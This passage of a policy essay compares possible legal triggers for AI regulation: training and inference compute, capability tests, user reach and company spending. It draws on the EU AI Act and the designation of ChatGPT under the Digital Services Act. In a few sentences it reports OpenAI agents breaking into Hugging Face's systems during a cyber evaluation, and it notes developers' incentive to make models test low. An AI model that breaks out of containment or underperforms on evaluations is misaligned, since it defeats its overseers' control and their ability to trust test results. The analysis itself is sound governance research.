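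The order of the stages also determines what happens when a test is inconclusive. If compute triggers the duties and a favorable test result can end them, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol stays covered until it is reliably tested. If the duties start only once a test proves that the model has the ability, it is not covered in the meantime. For a dangerous ability, starting with compute seems better, and it gives the company a reason to make the test work.

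A safe harbour addresses a developer's fear of getting the answer wrong. The law prescribes a procedure, and a developer that follows it honestly and whose model scores below the capability threshold has met its obligation, even if the model later proves more capable. The exemption for modified models in the EU's draft code of practice works similarly. But the prescribed tests may become the only ones anyone runs. DeepSeek-R1's faulty result of 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at the first step. A safe harbour should therefore lapse after some months, or as soon as the developer has good reason to doubt the result.

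Outside evaluators could reduce developers' temptation to have their models score low, and the leading companies already use them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among those that tested the model before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual restrictions and access to the model's unedited reasoning.

But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If an evaluator's findings decided whether a law applied, the evaluator would need a legal right to similar access and to publish its findings. Illinois's yearly audits, which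 begin in 2028, will provide some experience with outside checks, although they apply only to companies already above 10^26.

### The four tests applied

| | General benchmark score | Test for a dangerous ability | Regulator's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Better than compute for ability, but does not measure danger | Best, for the ability it tests | Potentially best, if the evidence is good |
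| Known early | No, the developer needs a trained model | No, and testing can take weeks | No, the decision comes last |
| Simple to determine | Yes, with fixed instructions | No, experts have to interpret the results | No |
| Outsiders can check | Yes, after release | Only with special access | Only if the regulator publishes its reasons |

The entry on outside checks differs from Heim and Koessler's view that evaluations are harder to verify than compute. Their view is right for dangerous abilities and for models that a company uses internally and never releases. For general benchmarks on released models, the opposite seems true. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models without the developers' records, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm how much compute went into GPT-4o.

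Better tests cannot remove the timing problem with capability evaluations. A developer can estimate compute before the model exists, and Erben and colleagues defend it as the best available proxy before deployment. OpenAI has far more staff and expertise than most regulators, yet it needed more than three weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to deciding that it was. Some relevant abilities may appear even later. Recital 111 of the AI Act accepts that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

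Evaluations could therefore replace compute as the trigger for duties that begin at or after release, such as publishing a safety report, restricting access or paying for an audit. They could not trigger a duty to protect a model from theft during training, or to notify a regulator before a large training run. A law with both kinds of duties also needs an earlier trigger, which lawmakers could set low because models later found harmless in testing would be exempt from further duties.

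## Inference compute as the trigger

A model's evaluation results depend partly on how much inference compute, the operations it performs when it runs, it is allowed to use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open mathematics problems on a budget of $300 per problem. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to 5. The testers used the same version of the model throughout, so its training compute did not change. A training-compute threshold can't detect such a gain, so some researchers want to count inference compute.

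### How a fixed model does better with more compute

A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. The simplest way to give it more compute is to let it write more tokens before its final answer, so it can work in steps, check them and start again after a mistake.

A user can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *n* attempts:

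chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 100. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer program with good tests and hard for a business strategy. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, its chance of success may be zero however many attempts it makes.

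The third method is to run many copies of the model at once as agents, which divide up the problem or try different approaches. This saves time and lets the system work through more material than one copy could handle.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is an older example of how large the gain can be. Its trained network could choose a move directly or use a search that explored thousands of possible continuations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, gives the network's rating without search as 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network's rating rose to 5,185, far above any human player.

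### Two solutions or five

The 68 mathematics problems come from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark built from questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these questions, chose ones that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

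Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the problems. In further attempts with Astra, Epoch AI also varied the agent's setup. The table covers all attempts on the problems that Astra solved at least once.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
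|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the original limit probably explains why Astra missed them. Chance also mattered, since most of the attempts on those three problems failed. Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts on the problems it never solved. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so roughly eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the set-up and the number of attempts varied, and Epoch AI doesn't count the extra solutions in Astra's score.

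The costs also include writing a proof in Lean, which can be much harder than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The benchmark lets a model delegate work to subagents, but this may not have contributed much. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the same agent software did no better than a basic agent on a different set of open conjectures. They kept the software because future models might use it better.

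By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count of 17 combines different models and methods, so it doesn't measure the effect of extra inference compute.

### The exchange rate with training compute

If a tenfold increase in inference compute were always worth the same increase in training compute, a law could convert one into the other. Ord cites a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. On their evidence, using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. Ord suggests a rule of thumb within that range, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

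effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four extra orders of magnitude. Under the rule, this is equivalent to adding 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. At the low and high ends of the range, the equivalent would be 10^26 and 10^28 operations.

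The same range implies that a model trained below a legal threshold could match one trained at the threshold by using more inference compute. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.4 × 10^24 operations, would need only 3 to 9 times as much inference compute to match a similar model trained with 10^25 operations, but 30 to 860 times as much to match one trained with 10^26.

These rates are averages, and they vary a lot by task. According to Ord, extra inference compute helps most when a solution is easy to verify, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. It helps much less with questions that depend on knowing a fact. He notes that many methods reach a plateau, after which more compute has no effect until researchers find a better method. Developers were raising those plateaus quickly when he wrote in early 2025. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000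 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

The 2026 Erdős results can't provide a new exchange rate, because Epoch AI measured dollars and tested larger budgets on only one model. But they suggest that a single rate would be misleading. On problem 571, a larger budget apparently turned failure into success, but on most problems it made no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same $300 per problem as Astra and solved none.

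### Four quantities a law could count

A law that refers simply to inference compute could mean the compute used for one answer, the most that one user can buy, the total that a provider uses for all its customers, or the compute used to generate training data for another model. A common formula makes them comparable:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The multiplier is two instead of six because the model isn't learning. Like the training formula, this one leaves out attention, so it gives too low a figure for very long reasoning. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. To use 10^26 operations, it would have to produce:

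10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 34 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible cases for the same model, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

| Quantity | Example | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | A short reply | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 |
| One answer | A reply after long reasoning | 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 |
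| The most a user can buy | A $300 limit | 3 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Provider's total | A trillion tokens a day for a year | 3.7 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Training data | 100 trillion generated tokens | 10^14 | 2 × 10^25 |

The largest figure is more than a hundred billion times the smallest, so no single threshold would work for all of them. A threshold of 10^19 would not cover the user with $300 to spend, but the provider's total would pass it after 50,000 short replies. A threshold of 10^26 might suit the provider's total, but one user would have to spend about $5 billion to reach it. Even the $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on the Erdős problems would buy about 4 × 10^21 operations at the assumed price and model size, which is less than a thousandth of the EU's training threshold.

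Compute per answer is a poor measure of ability unless one also knows the model, since a small model that reasons at length can use as much compute as a large one that replies at once. It is also hard to define a single answer when an agent works for 15 hours and delegates tasks to copies of itself. A user could also divide a long task into many short requests.

The most inference compute a user can buy is closer to what a regulator wants to know, because it limits how far anyone can raise the model's ability. A provider can set this limit itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that all the large providers it examined already restrict how quickly each customer can send requests. But a user might spread requests across several accounts, which the survey treats as one of the threats to such controls.

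A provider's total inference compute mostly measures popularity. A model that drafts routine emails for a hundred million people could easily pass 10^26 operations, while a model that helps one group design a weapon would use very little. Ordinary commercial use is enough to make the total large. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference used about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that inference's share will grow.

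Only the compute used to generate training data can be known before release, because the developer has already used it. A developer cannot reliably forecast how much compute its customers will use, and researchers may later find better ways to use extra compute with the same model. If the developer publishes the weights, it also loses control over the model's use. Anyone with enough chips can run the model for as long as they like, and neither the developer nor a regulator will know how much compute they use. A law could place duties on cloud companies that host open-weight models, but it would not cover users who run the models on private hardware.

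### Model-generated training data

Inference compute is also part of training when one model generates data to train another. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data toward the Act's threshold. Ansari says existing thresholds don't cover inference, which is right for compute used to answer customers but overlooks this recital.

Erben and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compute that a law might attribute to synthetic data: the compute used to train the model that wrote it, to run that model, and to train the new model on the result. The last is ordinary training compute. If a law counted the first, any model trained on the answers of a model that took 10^26 operations to train would itself be above 10^26, however small it was.

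The compute used to run the first model is more reasonable to count but hard to define, because developers often generate many answers and discard most of them. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes training text for a smaller one with 20 billion, and the developer keeps 10 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model on that text takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

| Share of generated text kept | Operations to generate all of it | Total with training |
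|---|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| One token in 10 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| One token in 100 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The smaller model is well below the EU threshold if the developer keeps all the text, and 20 times above it if the developer keeps 1 per cent. Stricter selection may well improve the model, but probably not by as much as using 60 times the training compute would. If the law ignored the discarded text, the total would be 3.2 × 10^24 in all three cases, and a developer could improve its model by selecting more strictly without changing the total.

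Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's practice games would count because the program learned from moves chosen by its own latest version. Generating those games also took most of the compute: choosing a move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on it took only about 10^11. They would exclude reusable synthetic data, such as a stored collection of mathematical solutions, even if generating it took just as much compute.

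The study's practical argument is that nobody can reconstruct how much compute was used to generate many existing datasets. It gives the example of UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers from 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. But excluding this compute creates a loophole, because a developer can generate a reusable dataset before training instead of similar material during training. The study acknowledges that its approach fits poorly with recital 111. The Commission seems to have followed the recital, since PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines count synthetic data generation. California's SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data.

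One compromise would be to count data the developer generated or paid someone to generate, including what it discarded, but not data that was already public. The developer has records of its own generation runs and invoices for any data it bought. This count could still overstate a model's ability, but the developer could correct that through testing.

### What inference scaling does to training thresholds

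Ord thinks inference scaling could make regulating models by training compute unworkable. He suggested in 2025 that OpenAI's deep research, a tool that spends a long time searching and reasoning before it writes a report, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while staying below that number itself. Ansari describes inference as the gap that researchers have identified most clearly and legislators have addressed least, but still considers training thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

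Erben and colleagues reply that downstream companies and users apply most of these techniques, so they fall outside thresholds aimed at developers. That is a fair account of who should have the duties, but it doesn't make an efficient model less dangerous when run at length. The Commission can designate such a model, provided it finds out what the model can do with a large amount of inference compute.

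Heim and Koessler's defence of training compute as an early, checkable filter holds up better. Under Ord's formula, multiplying inference compute by the same factor improves every model equally. If all users had the same inference budget, the models with the most training compute would still lead, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would not have to change relative to them. But a threshold meant to cover a constant level of ability would have to fall whenever people learned to use more inference compute. In practice, models differ in how well their developers have trained them to reason, so even ranking them by training compute is unreliable.

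Ord also sees some benefits for safety. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to be useful, a thief who steals its weights still has to pay for that compute, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A developer with a given number of chips can also run fewer copies at once. If each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

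This protects society from sudden mass use more than from a single determined user. One of Astra's solutions to problem 74 cost $47, and the most expensive solution to any of the problems cost $1,384. If a dangerous task cost about as much, the price would deter hardly anyone serious about it.

Inference compute used inside a company raises a different problem. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new version to reach the same answers directly, and repeat the process, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The training total would include this compute, but Ord argues that the EU threshold leads to oversight only once the company deploys the model in the EU. Pistillo, whom Ansari cites, reads the Act more broadly and finds only narrow exceptions for systems used internally. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can also begin before a model is released.

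### Proposals to combine the two

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure of performance should include inference compute as well as training compute, because developers can use more of one to make up for less of the other. Erben and colleagues agree that a combined measure could be useful in some contexts. Neither work proposes a legal formula, and the obvious candidates have serious defects.

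The simplest trigger of this kind would count all the compute a model uses over its lifetime, in both training and inference. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 10^25 operations, would reach a threshold of 10^26 once customers had generated 4.5 × 10^14 tokens. Continued use would bring it into the regulated class even though it had not become more capable.

A law could instead turn Ord's rule of thumb into a threshold for effective compute, though he offers it only as a way to estimate ability. Take a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations whose provider lets customers use 100 times the normal inference compute. With the exponent of 0.7, its effective compute is about 7.5 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26, but with an exponent of 1 it is 3 × 10^26, above the threshold. Both exponents are consistent with the evidence. Someone would also have to define "normal" for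 models that always reason before they answer.

Ord considers a two-part threshold that avoids measuring use. It would cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and also any model above a lower number, such as 10^24, whose developer trained it to benefit from large amounts of inference compute. The rule would clearly cover DeepSeek-R1. Whether it would cover V3 is less clear, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on solutions written by an early version of R1. Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer bright lines. As developers train more of their models to reason, the lower number would also become the threshold for nearly all of them.

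He has a more basic objection to counting inference at deployment toward the threshold. Training thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how somebody uses the model. The same weights could be regulated in one company's data centre and unregulated in another's.

### Inference compute on the four tests

| | One answer | The most a user can buy | Provider's total | Model-generated training data |
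|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Poorly without knowing the model and task | Better, if combined with the model's ability | Poorly for ability, because it reflects popularity | Partly, but discarded data distorts it |
| Known early | No | Only if the provider sets a limit before release | No | Yes, before the new model's release |
| Simple to determine | No, because users can split tasks | No, because users can combine accounts | Yes, for a provider's own service | No, without a rule on discarded and reused data |
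| Outsiders can check | Only with the provider's records | Published limits, but not use across accounts | Only with the provider's records | Rarely |

Measuring inference compute is the least of these difficulties. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request because they bill by the token, and that they can usually report reasoning tokens separately. To convert tokens into operations, a regulator would also need the number of active parameters, which companies often keep secret. The regulator couldn't easily check the result against electricity use, because Ansari found no provider that offers energy figures for individual requests.

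Access to detailed records also affects customers' privacy. A regulator could calculate a provider's total inference compute from billing data without reading anyone's conversations, but it would need much more information to find out whether a large purchase served one dangerous project or many harmless ones. The available controls work best when the provider cooperates, and none of the 20 that Ansari examines is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

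Inference compute would be more useful as a condition of testing than as a trigger. Evaluators could limit the spending and the number of attempts on each task, as Epoch AI did with the Erdős problems. A regulator could then test a model at both an ordinary budget and the largest one a serious attacker might afford, so that a developer couldn't make the model look safe by stopping it early. Officials would have to revise these budgets too, because $300 buys more inference compute as prices fall, and the same compute achieves more as methods improve.

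## Deployment scale as the trigger

The total inference compute that a provider uses mostly reflects how popular its model is. A law could measure popularity more directly by counting the people or businesses that use the model, which the AI Act calls its reach. Under recital 110 of the Act, systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as with its capabilities. The EU already enforces a user-count trigger for websites and apps under the Digital Services Act, set at 45 million monthly users. On 31 August 2026, the Commission applied it to ChatGPT.

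### Harms that grow with use

Suppose one chatbot conversation in 100,000 leads someone to do something harmful, such as stopping a medicine, and each user has ten conversations a month. With 10,000 users, that is one case a month, and with 45 million it is 4,500. Neither training compute nor a capability evaluation would distinguish the two situations, because the model is the same in both.

However, this arithmetic alone doesn't justify singling out popular models. If the same 45 million people used 450 different models, with 100,000 users each and the same error rate, there would still be 4,500 cases a month, and a threshold of a million users would cover none of them. The single model is a better target partly because correcting it protects everyone at once. Its errors, such as a political slant, also push all its users in the same direction, while the slants of 450 models would partly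 cancel out across a population.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), deals mainly with slants of this kind. Its examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that puts gender stereotypes into stories, and one that misinforms people about climate change. None of these harms requires an advanced model. Röttger and colleagues consider them less severe than harms from dangerous abilities, but "almost certainly materialising right now". They give no measurements of the effect on users, so their confidence comes from how widely people already use the models.

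Dependence on one supplier also grows with reach. If thousands of companies run their customer service on one model, a faulty update disrupts them all at once. The number of business users is a rough measure of this dependence, but it doesn't reflect how easily each company could switch to another model, and it counts a hospital the same as a gift shop. The reach study leaves out use in critical settings such as healthcare and finance.

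### Ten thousand business users

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model. One criterion is the model's impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes to be high once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion and has no numerical threshold.

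This presumption is much weaker than the one based on compute. When a model passes 10^25 operations, its provider has to notify the Commission and the extra duties begin. A model that passes 10,000 business users takes on those duties only if the Commission designates it, and the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria first. The annex doesn't require the provider to report how many business users the model has.

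The wording is ambiguous. A bank with 50,000 employees and a freelance translator might each count as one business user. "Made available" also suggests access rather than use. Many companies sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. A company with 10,000 business customers on its API could therefore reach the number with every model it offers them, even those that hardly anyone uses. A developer that publishes its model's weights makes them available to every business in the EU, but none of those businesses has to register.

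The Act is also unclear on whether reach alone can be enough. Under recital 111, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could rely on that definition to argue that reach isn't enough, because a recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it.

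Even if the Commission designated such a model, the resulting duties might not fit the model's risks. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice and found that its four main risks all concerned advanced capabilities, while bias and harm to democratic processes were only on a secondary list. Protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce its political slant, although the general duty to assess risks could cover that slant.

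### What the reach study would count

The study defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, for example by typing a prompt or uploading a document. It excludes people who only read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count. This definition is practical, but it leaves out many people the model affects. If 50 insurers used one model to assess claims from 20 million customers, its reach would count only the few thousand employees who work with it.

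Each month, every company that offers a model would report three numbers for its EU users:

- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests
- unique internet addresses that did so without registering
- API customers that did so

The minimum number of requests should be above one, to exclude people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The authority would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest that only companies with at least some thousands of users should report, which they expect would include hundreds of companies. Reach would affect a model's classification only when the model had millions of users. They describe both figures as expectations because there is very little public data on EU users, so they would start the reporting several months before officials fix the thresholds.

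The number of API customers doesn't show how many people use a model through those customers' apps. In an invented example, a developer has 1.2 million users on its own chatbot and 3,000 API customers, one of which runs a travel app with 900,000 users. The developer's own reports add up to 1,203,000, and the travel company's report raises the total to 2,103,000. If the other 2,999 customers each run an app with 800 users, the model reaches another 2.4 million people, all of whom a reporting threshold of 1,000 users would miss. The study expects a few large companies to serve most users, in which case the loss would be small, but nobody can confirm this until the reports come in.

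Some people would also be counted in several reports because they use the same model in a chatbot, an office program and a phone app. The study describes this double counting as negligible, again without data.

### Resale, open weights and shared products

Users often reach a model through a company other than its developer. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its cloud service Bedrock, and the hosting company Replicate offers Meta's Llama models. Under the study's scheme, Amazon and Replicate would report their own user numbers. The study uses "provider" for any company that offers a model, but under the AI Act the provider is normally the developer. The study leaves open whether the Act allows officials to demand reports from companies that offer a model but don't count as its provider under the Act.

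Open-weight models make this problem worse, because the developer may have no contact with the companies that run its model. Counting downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, doesn't help much, because a download can serve anywhere from nobody to a million people. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads for this reason, along with search volume and press coverage. They would count use through any company's service, including private services for employees. They would not count individuals who run a model on their own computers, because they don't expect them to affect a threshold in the millions.

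Deciding who should have the duties is harder. Suppose several hosting companies report a total of 5 million users for a model that a small research group released for free. The group would face expensive obligations because of other companies' success, and it couldn't withdraw the weights. Hosts may also run modified versions, which might all stay below the trigger if officials counted each one separately. Counting them together would make the group responsible for users of versions it had never seen.

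One product can also contain several models. According to the study, a survey could not show how many people use each one, because people know that they use ChatGPT but often don't know which model answers them. The company knows which model answers, but it could restart the count by replacing its model every few months. The Commission's practice of treating everything built on one pre-training run as a single model would limit these restarts.

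### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems by counting the users of a service, whatever software it runs on. Every six months, online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU. If the number reaches 45 million, the Commission designates the service as "very large". The company must then assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

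The limit represents 10 per cent of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it by delegated act if the population changes by at least 5 per cent, or about 22 million people, from its 2020 level. By October 2025, the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). This instruction is much clearer than the AI Act's duty to amend the compute threshold "when necessary", and it is easier to follow because a population changes far more slowly than training compute.

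The legislators also set a deadline for an early review of the limit, which the Commission met in November 2025. It found the limit "well calibrated", based largely on how many services it had designated and how varied they were. That is evidence that the limit captures large services, but not that large services are the dangerous ones. The next evaluation is due by 17 November 2027.

| | Annex XIII | Reach study | Digital Services Act |
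|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Registered businesses with access to a model | People who send requests to a model | People who use a service or see its content |
| Number | 10,000 | Probably millions | 45 million |
| Who reports | Nobody has to | Every company that offers the model, above a minimum size | The service |
| Effect of passing it | One factor in a designation | One factor in a designation | Designation |
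| How it changes | Delegated act | Officials recalibrate it | Delegated act, after a 5 per cent change in population |

The disputes have been about how to count users, not about the limit. The online shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' part makes it a platform under the act. The Commission counted all of Zalando's more than 83 million users. Zalando claimed about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025, the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, ruling that it could assume all visitors had seen other sellers' products because Zalando couldn't tell which ones had (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). An AI law could use the same rule for products that contain several models. A company that didn't know which model had answered which user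 would have all its users counted for each model, so it would have a good reason to keep records.

Zalando also complained that some companies reported visitors and others only logged-in customers. The Commission can prescribe a method by delegated act, but Euronews (2025) reported in March that it hadn't. The choice of method can decide whether a service exceeds the limit. The Commission's list of designated services gives LinkedIn 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the limit, and 132.5 million visits by people who hadn't logged in. The higher figures for Zalando and LinkedIn are nearly three times the lower ones, whereas two estimates of a model's training compute usually differ by at most a factor of two.

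### Ten months to designate ChatGPT

Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI reports only the users of ChatGPT's search feature. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, their number rose from 11.2 million in October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just under the Act's limit. In the next six months, the average was 120.4 million.

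The Commission began its assessment in October 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and was still working on it the following April (The Star, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The user count was far above the limit, but lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because services should be classified by what they do. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

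The designation therefore took about ten months from the start of the assessment, and the duties begin four months after designation. This delay is tolerable for a service that lasts many years, but a regulator that took as long to designate a single model would often finish after the developer had replaced it.

The decision may also leave much of ChatGPT's use outside the strictest duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use the chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They argue that OpenAI should have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to the search engine. If the Commission agrees, the Digital Services Act will already cover many of the harms discussed in the reach study, at least for the most popular chatbot. The Act would still miss a model that reached 100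 million people through 50 separate apps with 2 million users each.

### Harm without users

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. The agents weren't working for customers, so a count of users would have given no warning, however popular the model was or later became. The reach study would count OpenAI's own employees if they used the model through an internal service, but a few thousand employees are far below a trigger in the millions. Running more agents wouldn't raise the count either, because a tester who runs hundreds of them is still one user.

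Reach is an equally poor measure of the danger from a released model that helps one person make a biological weapon. If officials counted restricted versions separately, reach might even rank the most dangerous ones last, because careful companies give the fewest people access to the versions with the strongest abilities. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1, for example, and OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

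Reach tracks risk well for small harms that add up, but very badly for severe harms that need only one user or none. It is also measured late. The Digital Services Act's figure, for example, is an average over six months of use.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how many people use a model. The Commission's list relies mainly on figures from the companies themselves, although officials made their own determination for two pornography sites, Pornhub and Stripchat. Cloud companies can potentially confirm a developer's compute, as Erben and colleagues note, but nobody outside a company holds a comparable record of everyone who uses its model. Figures published for other purposes may not help either. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months to September 2026, but warns readers not to use the number for anything except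 compliance with the act.

### Adding reach to an earlier measure

Röttger and colleagues propose only that reach be one criterion among several, and these objections do not defeat that proposal. Training compute could still trigger the early duties, and reach could later trigger others suited to widespread use, such as testing for political bias and planning for outages.

The effect of a user threshold depends on how the law combines it with the compute threshold. If a model had to pass both 10^25 operations and a million users, its developer would have no duties until after release, and the law would lose the main advantage of using compute. If passing either threshold were enough, the law would cover more models, and each threshold should bring its own duties, since a popular translation model with modest abilities has little need for protection against foreign spies. A law could also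 keep 10^25 for all models and add a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models with more than a million users. That would cover DeepSeek-V3 if it became popular in the EU, but not a university's model of the same size that only researchers use.

A threshold based on reach can also apply before a new model is released, if the law counts the users of the service that will offer it. Once the Commission has designated a service under the Digital Services Act, the company must assess new functions that are likely to have a critical impact on its risks before deploying them. An AI law could likewise require a company with a very popular product to assess every new model before adding it to that product. This rule wouldn't cover a new company's first product until it became popular, which can happen quickly. For example, the Chinese marketplace Temu opened in the EU in April 2023 and reported 93.7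 million monthly users by October 2024.

Such a law could also cover an established company's internal testing. OpenAI reported 120.4 million EU users of ChatGPT search about nine months before its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the law could have applied to that test. But the user count would then be a way to choose which companies to regulate, and would provide little information about the model being tested.

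## Company revenue and research spending as the trigger

A law could choose companies by their finances, instead of looking for dangerous models, and regulate how they develop AI in general. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They call this approach entity-based because the duties belong to the business and not to a model. California, New York and Illinois already use company revenue, but only to decide which developers of frontier models have the full set of duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could cover a company that had not yet trained a model.

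### Risks that come from the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers will find training compute increasingly difficult to define. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier saved copy, or a developer may test a new technique that brings no improvement, and lawmakers have to specify whether the compute used in these cases counts. In a harder case, a developer uses a model above the threshold to help discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. A spending total avoids most of these questions, because money spent on failed runs, unsuccessful experiments and synthetic data all counts, whichever model it was for.

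Their other main reason is that some risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own models. A dishonest employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A developer might run hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, together as one powerful system. A capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge could also be dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it. A law that regulates models one at a time could easily miss all of these risks.

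The paper compares AI developers to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so many financial rules apply to the bank itself. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits the bank comparison, because it depended on how well OpenAI had contained its agents as well as on what those agents could do.

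Regulating the company also changes the duties. A model-based law has to define what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. Under an entity-based law, a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and report major decisions in between. It would still have to judge which decisions were major, so part of the difficulty of evaluating capabilities would move from the trigger to the duties. That seems better, because a company that underrated its model would still be subject to the law, whereas under a capability trigger it might not be covered at all. The company would also have less reason to avoid testing, since a bad result couldn't bring it under the law.

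### The working group's four kinds of threshold

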